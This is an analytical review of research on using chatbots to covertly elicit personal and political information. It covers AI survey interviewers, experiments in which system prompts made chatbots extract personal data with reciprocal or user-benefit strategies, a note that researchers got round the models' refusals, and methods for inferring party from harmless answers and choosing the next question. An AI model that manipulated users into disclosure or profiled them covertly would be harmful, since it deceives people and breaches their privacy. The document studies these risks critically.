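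The telephone evidence is even thinner. In *AI Telephone Surveying*, Leybzon, Tirumala and colleagues (2025) tested an AI caller on 104 members of a panel run by SSRS, an American polling company. The caller identified itself as an AI at the start of each call. Of the 70 people who picked up in the main trial, 29 hung up during the introduction, 11 stopped partway and 30 finished. The trial had no human callers for comparison, so nobody can say how many of the 29 hung up because of the AI.

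A few days later, 24 people who had answered at least one question took part in a follow-up survey. Most said they were at least as comfortable talking to an AI as to a human about sensitive subjects such as money and crime, and six said they were more comfortable. But a human interviewer conducted the follow-up, so people who hold back with human interviewers may have done so here too. The follow-up also excluded people who hung up during the introduction. The lead researchers work for the company that built the caller.

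The lack of a human listener may also make people careless. Leybzon and colleagues noticed a couple of people giving the same answer to a series of questions without listening to each one in full. In Guven and colleagues' experiment, all the students could press a button to skip a question. Five of the 20 who talked to the AI did so, 22 times in all, while none of the 21 who talked to a human did. Those five may have felt freer to refuse, or they may have grown tired of the AI's many follow-ups. Someone who wants honest opinions might prefer a skipped question to a false answer, but skipped questions would leave gaps in the profiles a deployer collects.

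### Are the measurements more accurate?

An AI interviewer can record an honest answer incorrectly. In the first round of the SSRS trial, the AI sometimes recorded people who called themselves "liberal" as "somewhat liberal", without asking whether they meant that or "very liberal". The developers fixed this before the main trial. Voice systems also transcribe some words incorrectly, and Tirumala and colleagues cite an average error rate of about 11% of words for live transcription.

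Asking people to check a chatbot's record of their views doesn't reliably catch its errors. When Barari and colleagues' chatbot classified people's reasons for their views on the economy and asked whether it was right, they said yes 96% of the time, but independent human coders agreed with only 67% of the classifications. People also chose "none of the above" less than 5% of the time, although the coders thought it was the right category for 10% to 40% of answers. Agreeing with a chatbot is easier than correcting it, so if the *Courier* asked its users to confirm its inferences, it would probably collect many false confirmations.

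Summaries of many interviews can also mislead. Austin and colleagues had a model list the main reasons people gave and estimate how common each was. In one summary, it rated family and humanitarian concerns as highly common among supporters of legal status for immigrants, though only about 14% mentioned them. It rated the lack of a criminal record as less common, though 49% mentioned it. A campaign that relied on this summary would have a reasonable list of its audience's concerns but would misjudge which were most common. Labelling the comments individually worked much better. In a check of 300 labels, the researchers found four clearly wrong and 16 doubtful.

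Interviews can still pick up things that ordinary surveys miss. Wuttke and colleagues interviewed people in Germany about migration in September and October 2025, then gave them standard survey questions on the same subject. On an 11-point scale from easier to more restricted immigration, supporters of the centre-left SPD averaged 5.2 and supporters of the liberal FDP about 6.5, but the two groups talked about the subject quite differently. Social cohesion made up 19% of what SPD supporters said about it, compared with 9% for FDP supporters, who usually began with the labour market. A campaign could use that difference, which the scores don't show, to choose its arguments.

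These results come from 571 of the 1,039 people originally assigned to an interview. The researchers could not match interviews to survey answers for about a quarter of participants, because people had to type in an ID number, and others dropped out, particularly when they had to use voice. Participants who finished generally thought the conversation captured their views better than the survey did, but people's satisfaction with a description of themselves is weak evidence that it is accurate.

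Better evidence would be interviews that predict people's later choices. Geiecke and Jaravel cite a study by Chopra and Haaland in which AI interviews about why people avoid the stock market predicted the choices participants made in a follow-up survey eight months later. So AI interviews can collect real information about people, at least about investing. None of the political studies described here tested whether the interviews predicted votes or other behaviour.

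### Interviews can change the opinions they measure

Austin and colleagues repeated their closed questions at the end of the survey to see whether people had changed their answers. People who had explained their first answer to the AI were more likely to have changed it than people who got no follow-up, by 13 percentage points on immigration and 8 points on tariffs.

The changes tended to make opinions slightly more extreme. On a measure that could run from −3 to 3, the average shift towards the extremes was 0.064 for immigration and 0.045 for tariffs. The fixed "why" question produced similar estimates, of 0.057 and 0.024, although these were too uncertain to distinguish from no effect. The shift may therefore come more from having to give reasons than from having an AI ask for them.

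People who talked to the AI before seeing any closed questions were also more favourable to legal status for immigrants, by 0.35 points on a seven-point scale. Their views on tariffs showed no such difference. The AI may not have caused the difference by itself, because this group also read a sentence saying that they had now thought the issue through. Wuttke and colleagues could not have detected such a shift, because all their participants did the interview before the survey.

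These effects are too small to make an AI interviewer useful for persuasion, but they matter more for the accuracy of the profile. Someone who has never thought much about tariffs may form a view during the conversation, and the deployer will then store it as though the person had held it all along.

### What would change if people did not know?

All these studies recruited people who expected to answer questions.

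| Study | How people came to take part | What they knew about the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Austin and colleagues | Online panel, paid $3 | Told they would chat with a bot |
| Geiecke and Jaravel | Prolific, a website for recruiting research participants | Asked afterwards to compare it with a human |
| Barari and colleagues | Commercial online panel | Agreed that they might talk to an AI |
| Guven and colleagues | Students, given a free lunch | Told on arrival which interviewer they had |
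| Wuttke and colleagues | Prolific and another panel | Told before they consented |
| Leybzon and colleagues | Telephone panel, paid for surveys | Told at the start of the call |

The *Courier*'s users have made no such agreement. A resident who wants to know when the swimming pool closes has little reason to answer 30 questions about her vote, and would probably find them strange. The large increases in word count are therefore a poor guide to what the *Courier* could collect in one visit. Barari and colleagues' experiment is a better guide, because a single request for a little more detail was enough to get reasons, and a chatbot can make such a request without seeming odd. But the first request to elaborate increased dropout by two to three percentage points, even among people who had signed up for a survey.

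Tiredness would also be a problem. In Wuttke and colleagues' study, people who typed wrote about 300 words on average, half as many as people who spoke, and their answers became shorter after about the tenth exchange. Many of them said they would prefer a standard survey next time. But Austin and colleagues' participants were almost as satisfied with the AI interviews as with the short survey, though the interviews took about twice as long for the same $3. Some people evidently like being asked what they think, and a covert interviewer could benefit from that without paying anyone. The *Courier* could also spread its questions over many visits.

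Hiding the purpose could make answers either more or less honest. The *Courier*'s users know they are talking to an AI, so they may feel as unjudged as some of the French voters did. They also have less reason to be guarded, because they don't know about the log. But they may agree with whatever the chatbot suggests to get back to their own question. The experiments on chatbots built to extract personal information provide more direct evidence.

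A persona account that poses as a human would lose whatever candour comes from talking to a machine. The most relevant experiment is Lucas and colleagues' *It's Only a Computer* (2014), in which an animated interviewer asked people about their health. The researchers told some participants that software controlled the interviewer and others that a person did. Those who believed it was software reported less fear of disclosing things about themselves and made less effort to manage the impression they gave. If the same is true of political opinions and modern chatbots, the AI label would help the *Courier* collect honest answers.

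Labelling the interviewer as AI may also have a drawback. Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024), whom Austin and colleagues cite, found that AI could help people feel heard, but that labelling it as AI reduced this effect. They were not studying interviews, and someone who feels heard does not necessarily disclose more. Guven and colleagues' experiment changed the interviewer and the label together, so it cannot separate the effect of using an AI interviewer from the effect of labelling it as AI.

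People usually wouldn't notice that an interviewer was an AI if it weren't labeled as one. *RealityTest* (2026) cites research that people cannot tell AI text from human text, and that they correctly identify AI speech only about 60% of the time. The missing experiment would give everyone the same modern AI interviewer, tell only some of them that it was an AI, and check their political answers against a reliable record. Consent rules make this experiment difficult to run, because some participants would have to believe they were talking to a human.

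## Can a chatbot be instructed to draw out personal information without alarming people?

It can, at least in a single short conversation. Zhan and colleagues got people to disclose much more about themselves by changing only a chatbot's system prompt, and people trusted one of the altered versions about as much as an ordinary chatbot. People most often gave their age, hobbies and country. The researchers did not set out to collect political opinions.

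### How the trial worked

The researchers recruited 600 people through Prolific, paid them $4 each for about 20 minutes, and randomly assigned each person to one of 12 chatbots. The chatbots combined four sets of instructions with three freely downloadable models: a small and a large version of Meta's Llama 3, and a small model from Mistral. The researchers then removed people who failed attention checks, barely chatted or filled in the survey carelessly, which left 502 people, or 40 to 45 per chatbot.

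All three models refused a plain request to ask users for personal information, and the researchers got round the refusals.

Participants knew they were talking to a chatbot but thought the study was about their experience of using one. They could discuss anything they liked. Afterwards they filled in a questionnaire. The researchers explained the real purpose only after that, and offered to withdraw participants' data. This practice, which researchers call incomplete disclosure, resembles the *Courier*'s arrangement, except that the participants knew they were in a study.

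The researchers counted disclosures using a language model trained to extract facts from text. It searched each conversation for 103 categories of personal information, from names to credit card numbers, and the score was the number of items it found. Someone who mentioned their age, a hobby and an illness would score three, whether or not any of it was true. One researcher labelled 60 conversations by hand, and those labels agreed closely with the model's (a kappa of 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

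### The four versions and the theory behind them

The benign chatbot had ordinary instructions to chat with the user. The direct version had to ask openly for personal information at every turn, without doing anything to encourage an answer.

The user-benefit version relied on people's willingness to give up privacy for something useful, as when someone who wouldn't tell a stranger their address gives it to a shop for a delivery. This chatbot had to answer the user's question before asking for something personal, and the researchers expected it to collect the most information.

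The reciprocal version relied on people's tendency to answer a personal disclosure with one of their own. Social penetration theory, published by the psychologists Irwin Altman and Dalmas Taylor in 1973, holds that relationships develop as people's disclosures cover more subjects and become more personal. *Beyond Small Talk* (Kwok, Ning and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that people tend to match the intimacy of what they have just heard. *Dynamic In-Group Persona Generation for Enhancing Human-AI Rapport* (2026) cites an experiment by Moon (2000) in which people disclosed more to a computer after it had disclosed something to them. The paper also notes that such disclosures help only when they seem relevant and appropriate.

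A chatbot has no personal experiences to share, so the reciprocal version told short stories about other people's. It also sympathised with users, accepted their feelings without judging them and assured them of confidentiality. Zhan and colleagues tested these features together, so they can't say which ones worked. The stories may have mattered least, since participants praised the chatbot's empathy and relevant questions, while a few called the stories inauthentic or unnecessary. The *Courier* would be lying if it assured users of confidentiality.

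### What people disclosed

All three malicious versions collected significantly more than the benign one, whose scores were mostly close to zero.

| Version | Items collected | False answers, by people's own account | Perceived privacy risk | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | Fewest | Few | Low | High |
| Direct | Most, level with user-benefit | More than benign or reciprocal | Higher than benign or reciprocal | Lower than benign or reciprocal |
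| User-benefit | Most, level with direct | More than benign or reciprocal | Higher than benign or reciprocal | Lower than benign |
| Reciprocal | More than benign, fewer than the other two | No clear difference from benign | Lowest of the malicious versions | No clear difference from benign |

According to King's College London's *AI Chatbots can be exploited to extract more personal information* (2025), malicious chatbots could get people to reveal "up to 12.5 times more" personal information. This figure is less informative than it sounds because the benign chatbot collected so little that even a handful of items would be a large multiple.

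The direct and user-benefit versions tied because they often behaved the same way. In 54% of its conversations, the direct version helped the user before asking for anything, although nobody had told it to.

It is less clear why the reciprocal version collected fewer items, since it asked for personal information about as often as the other two. It may have kept its questions close to the user's subject, and it is hard to ask someone's nationality naturally in a conversation about a difficult colleague.

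The large Llama model collected more personal information than either small model. It tended to ask several questions at once, and people noticed that it asked for a lot of information, but they didn't consider it riskier or less trustworthy. The Mistral model often asked for personal information in the first two or three exchanges and then stopped.

### False answers and what people noticed

Many participants protected themselves by lying or being vague. One gave his name as Josh and added that it was "fictitious for safety reasons". Others said they were between 21 and 25, or came from a small city. A false answer lets the user keep getting help without the awkwardness of refusing. *Hoovered up as a data point* (Malki, Polamarasetty and colleagues, 2025) lists falsifying data among the common ways of protecting privacy online. In its survey of 211 British chatbot users, few took protective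 steps of any kind, and only 7% had opted out of letting companies train models on their chats.

Zhan and colleagues found that participants were fairly honest about whether they had given false information. They sampled 70 people who said they had and 70 who said they had not, and compared their answers with what they had told Prolific about themselves. They could check 41 people in the first group, of whom 40 had lied, and 20 in the second, of whom 17 had told the truth.

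Of the 40 confirmed liars, 17 had talked to the user-benefit version, 16 to the direct version, four to the reciprocal version and three to the benign one. These counts aren't rates of lying, because the researchers could only catch people who had stated something Prolific also recorded, such as age or country, and a chatbot that asked for those facts more often would have produced more lies to catch. Still, the counts are consistent with the questionnaire, where people who talked to the reciprocal version were much less likely to report giving false data. The liars hid facts that they had already given to Prolific and that the researchers could look up, which suggests that the chatbot's questions, rather than the researchers, put them off.

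Questions that didn't fit the conversation bothered people most. One participant asked for help with changing jobs and expected questions about skills, but the chatbot asked for a name and age. Another was talking about siblings when the chatbot asked for contact details. Participants showed discomfort in about 34% of conversations with the direct version and 19% with the user-benefit version, and one said, "I felt like I was being interrogated."

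None of the people who used the reciprocal version reported discomfort with its questions, but they may still have noticed them. One participant said the chatbot had asked for some personal information, but so politely that it didn't matter. Another asked why an AI needed to know. The questionnaire measured trust and perceived risk, so it is better evidence that people were not alarmed than that they were unaware.

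### Which version was the most effective?

Of the three malicious chatbots, the reciprocal one collected the fewest items of personal information. In their abstract, Zhan and colleagues nonetheless describe the social strategies as the most effective while minimising perceived risk, and King's College London says that the reciprocal chatbots "emerged as the most effective". These descriptions are accurate only if "effective" means getting a fair amount of information while keeping people's trust.

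That is probably the right meaning for someone who builds audience profiles. Suppose the direct version gets ten items from each user and four are false, while the reciprocal version gets seven and one is false. (These numbers are invented, because the trial did not measure the share of false items.) Both records contain six true items, but four in ten entries in the direct version's record are false, and nothing marks which ones. If the deployer infers other things about the user from that record, the errors will carry over into those inferences.

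A false name would hardly matter to the *Courier*, which attaches its records to accounts, but a false age or home town could mislead it. Someone who says they are between 21 and 25 withholds their exact age but still tells a campaign nearly everything it wants to know about their age. The *Courier* also needs users to come back, so making them suspicious would harm it more than it would harm a scammer who needs real phone numbers from only a few victims.

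### The comparison with a form

Zhan and colleagues gave another 50 people an ordinary form before a promised chat. They offered a more personal experience in return for details such as age, income and religion, and made clear that answering was optional. Only 12 people (24%) provided anything. Four of those gave false information, including all three who completed every field.

The researchers compared this with the two chatbots that had collected the most, both of which used the large Llama model. Of the people who used the user-benefit version, 39 of 40 disclosed something, as did 40 of 43 with the reciprocal version. On average, people answered 84% of the personal questions the user-benefit version asked and 88% of those the reciprocal version asked.

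The gap in disclosure between the chatbots and the form is real but probably exaggerated. Form users could click a button to continue without providing data, whereas chatbot users had to ignore or refuse a question. It is also hard to get advice about your life without mentioning any of it, and mentioning a single hobby counted as a disclosure. The researchers also recruited the form group separately and compared it with the most successful chatbots.

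The difference in detail is more convincing. On the form, one person wrote, "I like country music". A participant who asked the reciprocal version for honeymoon advice described meeting their partner at 16 and getting engaged against their mother's wishes. A form question about marital status would not have drawn out that story, which would tell a profile builder more about the person's values than a ticked box.

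### A second experiment in China

*Power of Words* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2025) is the closest follow-up, but it used other models and strategies, so it is not a replication. In the study, 84 adults in China, mostly students, each had nine conversations with chatbots about study, work or everyday life. Some of the chatbots secretly tried to obtain one particular type of information, such as financial or medical details. Those that used manipulative strategies obtained at least one item of that type in 62% of conversations, compared with 20% for a chatbot that had the same hidden goal but did not use such strategies.

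The most successful version adapted its approach to each user, and people trusted it no less than the comparison chatbot. Many assumed it asked questions to help them better. One participant found it hard to refuse because the chatbot seemed so enthusiastic. But people had limits, and one refused to share a work password because company policy forbade it.

Zhang and colleagues did not check whether the answers were true, so some of the disclosures they counted may have been lies like those Zhan's team caught. Their website imitated ChatGPT, so the chatbot may have benefited from ChatGPT's reputation. They concluded that small models worked as well as large ones, but GPT-4o, a large model, wrote every reply that users saw, and the smaller models only helped to plan the replies.

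### Would it work for political opinions?

Neither experiment answers this question. Participants in both were paid to chat, and many may have assumed that a university would look after their data. The *Courier*'s users would have less reason to share personal information. But the chatbots in the first trial ran on models that were not especially capable even in 2025, and a newer model might be less likely to stop following its instructions or to ask four questions at once.

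People may also guard their politics less than other information. In *From Awareness to Practice*, Gumusel, Yan and Otenen (2026) asked 267 American chatbot users which kinds of personal data they would hesitate to share with a chatbot. About 95% chose credit card numbers and 70% chose medical information, but only 28.5% chose political affiliation. The sample was young and well educated, and people recruited each other through social media, so the exact numbers may not hold for Americans in general. What people say in a survey differs from what they do. But if the ranking is right, a question about politics would alarm fewer people than a question about their health.

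How well a question fits the conversation probably matters more. Zhang and colleagues' chatbots collected an average of 0.89 targeted items in conversations about study and 0.54 in those about everyday life, perhaps because study led more easily to the targeted information. The *Courier* can steer users towards local politics unusually easily, because they already ask about council services. But a question about immigration in a conversation about the swimming pool would be as jarring as asking a job seeker's age.

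### Longer relationships, companions and memory

People may tell a chatbot more as they get used to it. In *Bowling with ChatGPT*, Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) analysed the ChatGPT histories of 300 regular users from January 2023 to October 2025. Early on, 60–70% of them disclosed personal data, and this rose to over 90% after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024. Users disclosed something personal in more than 35% of exchanges in which they treated ChatGPT as a companion, compared with 18–20% when they used it as an adviser or assistant.

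These figures can't show that familiarity causes disclosure, because over the same period the model changed and people began to use it for more subjects, including their health. Companion conversations were also often about mental health, which is difficult to discuss without disclosing personal information. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) reports that some users of companion chatbots kept to daily routines or philosophy, while others described intense distress and suicidal thoughts. A company with those transcripts would know a great deal about a user's fears and relationships, though perhaps little about how they vote.

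Karnam and colleagues also found that users accepted a suggestion from ChatGPT, or answered a question it had added to the end of a reply, at least once in about 11% of conversations before GPT-4o and in almost 50% after it. This would make a covert chatbot harder to spot, because people who are used to a helpful chatbot asking something back have little reason to be suspicious when the *Courier* does it.

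Memory may also encourage disclosure. In *Memory-Driven Self-Disclosure and Relational Turning Points* (Sumida, Saeki and colleagues, 2026), 24 students talked for about five minutes a day, over ten sessions, to a voice agent that could recall earlier conversations. When students felt that the agent remembered and understood them, they tended to feel more comfortable discussing personal matters in the next session. The influence may run both ways, since students who already felt comfortable also tended to feel better remembered later. The study measured comfort, not what students disclosed, and every student used the agent with memory, so it can't show how they would have felt without it.

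A deployer that keeps profiles can use them to seem attentive. If the *Courier*'s chatbot greeted the resident by asking whether she had found another evening to swim, she might take it as good service, though the question would come from the same record that the consultancy reads.

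## How can harmless answers reveal political views?

Political views tend to go together with tastes, habits and values, so an answer about a hobby or a child's upbringing is some evidence, though weak, of a person's politics. One such answer rarely improves a guess by much, but several can justify a fairly confident guess if they don't all reflect the same fact about the person. Language models can now make these guesses without special training. In the most detailed test, GPT-4o read people's non-political posts and picked the right American party for between two-thirds and four-fifths of the people, compared with half for random guessing.

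### Why tastes go with politics

*LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives several reasons why people's tastes and habits can be linked to their politics. People choose friends and partners who resemble them, and then pick up each other's habits. Where people live can affect both their habits and their votes. For example, people in city centres are more likely to take the bus and, in many countries, to vote for the left. Sometimes a taste and a political view express the same underlying value. A link can also start by chance. If a band's first few fans happen to support the same party, and others copy people like themselves, the coincidence can become a lasting pattern. A small number of papers study these links, including two on why American liberals drink lattes.

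The reason an answer is linked to a political view matters to anyone building profiles. A link that comes from a shared value may hold for decades and in many countries, while one that began by chance may exist in only one country and disappear within a few years.

The clearest published example of a political question that doesn't look political is about raising children. Since 1992, the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey of voters, has asked which of two qualities is more important for a child to have. The four pairs include independence or respect for elders, and self-reliance or obedience. None of them mentions a party, a policy or a politician.

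Political scientists use the answers to measure authoritarianism, meaning here a preference for order and conformity over diversity and personal freedom. They ask about children partly because a direct question about, say, immigrants or the police would measure the same opinions they want to explain. In *Prius or Pickup?* (2018), Marc Hetherington and Jonathan Weiler argued that these four questions explain much of the divide between America's parties. People who prefer obedience and good manners in children are more likely to support strict policies on crime and immigration. White Americans who answer this way are also more likely to vote Republican, but a parent could answer all four questions without suspecting that the answers are linked to political views.

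### From answers to odds

Bayes' rule is the standard way to combine such clues. Suppose the *Courier*'s consultancy wants to know which of two invented parties, the Greens of Tarrow and the Valley Alliance, a resident supports. The parties are equally popular, so before she types anything, the odds are 1 to 1.

Each answer then changes the odds by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common the answer is among one party's supporters than among the other's. If 60% of Green supporters and 40% of Alliance supporters would pay more to keep the pool open in the evening, the ratio is 60 ÷ 40, or 1.5. The resident gives that answer. She also mentions that she takes the bus to work, which has a ratio of 2, and that she grows vegetables, which has a ratio of 1.3. (All these numbers are invented.) The rule is:

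posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio of each answer

3.9 = 1 × 1.5 × 2 × 1.3

Odds of 3.9 to 1 mean a probability of 3.9 ÷ 4.9, or about 80%, that she supports the Greens. None of the three answers alone would have raised the estimate above 67%.

The prior odds matter as much as the answers. If only one resident in five supported the Greens, the prior odds would be 1 to 4, and the same three answers would put the probability that a resident supports the Greens at 49%. A profiler who ignores how popular each party is will greatly overestimate support for small parties.

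The multiplication is also valid only if the answers are independent within each party. Among Green supporters, for example, those who take the bus must be no more likely than the rest to want the pool open late. This is often false. The resident may take the bus and use the pool because she lives in the town centre, where the Greens are strong. If her answers about the pool and the vegetables add no information once the consultancy knows she takes the bus, the correct odds are 2 to 1, or 67%, and the consultancy's estimate of 80% is too high.

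This error grows with the length of the conversation. Ten independent answers with a ratio of 1.5 each would give odds of about 58 to 1, or a probability of 98%. If all ten reflect only that the user lives in the town centre, the right figure is still 60%. A talkative user's profile can therefore look almost certain when it is only slightly better than chance. False answers bring each ratio closer to 1, so a profiler who doesn't allow for them will also be too confident.

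A language model can produce a guess directly from the whole conversation, using associations learned from its training text, without carrying out this calculation. The arithmetic is still useful for checking how much confidence a handful of remarks could justify.

### Choosing the next question

A profiler who can ask questions, and not just read what people post, can choose the ones most likely to help. The usual measure is expected information gain, the amount by which a question should reduce uncertainty on average. Uncertainty is measured in bits. For two groups, where *p* is the probability that the person belongs to one of them, it is:

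H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

When a person is equally likely to belong to either of two groups, the profiler starts with 1 bit of uncertainty. Suppose 60% of one group and 40% of the other would answer yes to a question. Whichever answer the person gives, the profiler is then 60% sure of their group. That leaves 0.97 bits of uncertainty, so the answer has provided about 0.03 bits of information. A question that splits the groups 80/20 leaves 0.72 bits and provides about 0.28, nearly ten times as much. A question that both groups answer in the same proportions provides no information about the person's group.

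The best next question depends on the answers so far, since asking about the bus is of little use once the profiler knows where someone lives. In *Adaptive Elicitation of Latent Information Using Natural Language*, Wang, Zollo and colleagues (2025) used a language model to choose questions this way, after training it on the questions and answers of many earlier people. For a new person, the model simulates likely answers to each possible question and picks the one that should most reduce its uncertainty about whatever it has to predict. For example, a researcher might want to know how the person would answer a thousand questions but have room to ask only five. The method beat simpler ways of choosing questions in several tests, including one on opinion polling.

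*Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) distinguishes asking about whatever is most uncertain from asking about whatever is most informative about a person's other preferences. The first approach can waste a question, because an answer can be hard to predict and still reveal little else. Nobody can predict whether a stranger prefers the window or the aisle seat, for example, but knowing would barely help predict their other preferences.

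People also have to answer the question, so *Dynamic Question Design for Efficient Estimation of Aggregate Human Preferences* (2026) adjusts the expected gain for the chance of a response. If only one user in ten answers an 80/20 question, it yields about 0.028 bits per user asked, slightly less than a 60/40 question that everyone answers. This gives a covert profiler a reason to prefer weak, natural questions to strong, intrusive ones. The calculation understates the case for harmless questions, because a user who finds a question strange may leave or start lying, as some did in the experiments on drawing out personal information.

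*VISTA* (Xu, Adams and colleagues, 2026) tested how few questions are needed to predict a person's other answers. It used answers from 5,652 people in the United States and Britain to the World Values Survey, which covers subjects such as religion, immigration, trust and science. The system chose questions one at a time, looked up each person's recorded answer, and tried to predict answers it had not seen. On average, it stopped after about 8 of the 131 available questions, having achieved 94% of the improvement in prediction that a person's full set of answers would have given. One question alone achieved 44%, while a standard adaptive test, of the kind used in education, never got beyond 42%.

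A few questions were enough because answers to different questions are correlated. The main dimension the system learned ran from religious, traditional and anti-immigration answers to their opposites, so a person's answers to a few questions helped predict their answers to many others.

The 94% is a share of the improvement in accuracy, however, and that improvement was small. The difference between 94% and 42% of it was only 1.65 percentage points, which implies that even the full questionnaire made predictions only about three points more accurate. Most of the accuracy came from knowing how people in general answer. The result was also weaker on a second survey, which covered Americans' opinions on medicine, science and risk and their general beliefs about the world. There, the system used a quarter of the questions to get 63% of the improvement.

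Xu and colleagues' respondents answered an open survey, and many of the questions were plainly political or religious. The *Courier* would have to find questions that fit a conversation about bin collections. It would also need data linking each harmless answer to how people vote, because a profiler can't calculate a likelihood ratio without it. Public surveys contain some of this data, and a language model has learned a rough version of it from its training text.

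### Guessing politics from ordinary posts

Modern concern about language models as profilers began with *Beyond Memorization* (2024), by Robin Staab and colleagues. According to *SPARC* (2026), they collected 520 real Reddit profiles, labelled them by hand with eight personal attributes, and showed that models could infer such attributes from the text without having memorised anything about the person. In the paper's best-known example, a commenter complains about waiting at a junction for a "hook turn", a manoeuvre that drivers associate with Melbourne. The attributes included age, location and income but nothing political, so the study did not measure how well such incidental clues reveal someone's politics.

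In a March 2026 paper, Lee and colleagues tested politics directly by giving posts from two websites to GPT-4o and a small, freely downloadable Llama model. The models had to choose between Republican and Democrat and rate their confidence from 1 to 5.

The first website was Debate.org, where people argued for or against a proposition and could state their party on their profile. The researchers used 22,265 arguments written between 2007 and 2018 by 3,511 people who had named one of the two main parties. Each debate had a category, such as politics, religion or music, and the researchers counted everything outside the politics category as non-political.

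Reddit users don't state a party, so the researchers inferred it from where they commented and how their comments were received. They took people who commented on popular posts in r/Conservative or r/democrats and left out those whose comments averaged more downvotes than upvotes, assuming that a forum's members upvote people on their own side. They sampled 1,000 users from each forum, collected up to 100 recent comments from each user, and discarded everything posted in the two forums. To check the method, five of the researchers guessed the party behind each of 50 comments from the forums. Individually they were right 85% of the time, and their majority verdict was right 92% of the time. The labels are therefore good but imperfect, and some of the model's apparent mistakes may be labeling errors.

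The researchers measured success with F1, which combines precision (how many of the people labelled Republican really are) with recall (how many of the Republicans the model finds):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Each score is the average of the F1 scores for the two parties. A perfect model would score 1 and random guessing would score 0.5. Because the groups were almost equal in size, the score is roughly the share of correct guesses.

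| What GPT-4o used | Debate.org | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| One text on any subject | 0.647 | 0.624 |
| One non-political text | 0.619 | 0.606 |
| A person's non-political texts, most confident guesses only | 0.685 | 0.799 |
| The same, after a stricter removal of political text | 0.670 | 0.722 |
| A person's political texts, most confident guesses only | 0.750 | 0.829 |

A single non-political text reveals only a little about its writer's political views. On such texts from Debate.org, the best older classifier scored 0.612, practically the same as GPT-4o, but researchers had to train it on labelled examples. The main change is that a profiler no longer needs thousands of these examples or the skill to use them.

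Combining texts helps much more, but the method matters. A simple majority vote gives a comment about a dishwasher the same weight as one about gun ownership. When GPT-4o reported its lowest confidence, its guesses were no better than chance, while at its highest confidence they scored above 0.8. Lee and colleagues therefore tried taking a majority vote of only GPT-4o's most confident guesses about each person. On Reddit, this meant using about 2 of a person's 21 non-political texts. Under Bayes' rule, the discarded texts have likelihood ratios close to 1, so they should barely change the odds, but in a simple majority vote they add noise.

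A profiler therefore needs only one or two revealing remarks from each person. The *Courier* could still get one after dozens of questions about parking.

Some subjects produced these remarks far more often than others. After politics, religion was the most revealing on Debate.org, with a score of 0.742, followed by subjects such as science (0.698) and health (0.687). Sport, music, fashion and films were much less revealing. The order was similar on both websites. Subjects were more revealing when people discussed them in language similar to that of political discussions, or when the same people also took part in political discussions.

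Some of the words behind the model's confident guesses, such as "abortion" and "tax", are political wherever they appear. Others, such as "Tesla", "boomer" and "Taylor Swift", have acquired political associations. "Space", "foods" and "penny" were of little use. Democrats and Republicans used some of the revealing terms, including "minimum wage", about equally often, so the model must have used the surrounding text as well.

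Much of this text was more political than the label "non-political" suggests. GPT-4o had classified whole Reddit forums by their descriptions, and it labelled r/antiwork, r/atheism and r/MarchAgainstNazis non-political. When the researchers used a second program to remove texts that looked political, the Reddit score fell from 0.799 to 0.722. That program was fairly poor at recognising political text on Reddit, so some probably remained. The lower score is therefore the better estimate of how much truly harmless comments reveal, but it may still be too high.

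The people in the study were also unusually easy to classify. They had either announced their party or won approval in a partisan forum, and people with that much interest in politics probably reveal their views more often than most of the *Courier*'s users would.

### Tests on newer models

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models might do better, but they already had little room to improve on the kinds of attributes Staab and colleagues studied. *GraphProfiler* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that its system got 86.7% right on SynthPAI, a set of Reddit-style comments by invented people, and 84.6% on a second dataset, PANDORA. Simpler systems that just read the text did about as well on SynthPAI.

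The system's new feature records which posts led to each inference. The system cited supporting evidence for over 98% of its predictions, so at least some of the wrong ones must have included evidence. A client who sees a quotation beside each entry in a profile may trust the profile too much.

For politics, the experiment closest to the *Courier*'s situation comes from *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2026). For two weeks, 38 American students used a chatbot for whatever they would normally ask one, including essays, recipes, coding and travel. They sent an average of about 90 messages each. The researchers then used two models to write a paragraph describing the student's political views from each conversation, and showed it to the student. Students rated the description at least somewhat accurate in 45% of cases for Claude Sonnet 4 and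 71% for GPT-4.1 Mini. The models gave no answer about politics far more often than about personality, typically because the conversation contained no clues.

These figures come from everyday use, and a chatbot instructed to steer users towards politics might collect more. But they are weaker evidence than Lee and colleagues' scores. A vague paragraph can seem accurate to almost anyone, and the researchers didn't test how students would have rated a description of somebody else. A model could also have based its guesses partly on the user being a student.

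In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) tested more recent models, though on an easier task. Six assistants talked to scripted users who expressed an opinion on one subject over several messages. After further questions, the user asked the assistant to place them on a scale from 0 (conservative) to 10 (liberal). The table shows the average placements after conversations about abortion, counting only those in which the assistant gave a number. It also shows how often each assistant gave one after conversations about abortion and about climate change.

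| Assistant | Gave a number (abortion) | Wants a total ban | Undecided | Wants no ban at all | Gave a number (climate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 29% | 0.3 | 5.0 | 8.4 | 2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 32% | 3.8 | 6.6 | 7.9 | 30% |
| Grok 4.3 | 99% | 0.1 | 5.0 | 9.8 | 100% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 67% | 0.1 | 5.0 | 9.9 | 28% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 51% | 3.1 | 6.1 | 8.0 | 36% |
| Gemma 4 | 50% | 0.0 | 5.0 | 10.0 | 61% |

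The users had stated their opinions outright, so the assistants only had to infer a general ideology from one opinion. Four of the six did so with great confidence, placing people near the ends of the scale. A real opponent of abortion might also want higher taxes and more public housing, and a score of 0.1 would be badly wrong for that person. The scripted users had no other opinions, so the audit couldn't detect this kind of mistake.

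Timoneda concluded that the assistants placed users correctly wherever the script had five levels of opinion, which is true of the overall trend but not of every step. After conversations about climate change, Claude placed the strongest sceptics at 4.2 and the milder ones at 3.4, in the wrong order. On Catalan independence, Grok placed moderate supporters slightly closer to the unionist end of the scale than people who said they couldn't decide.

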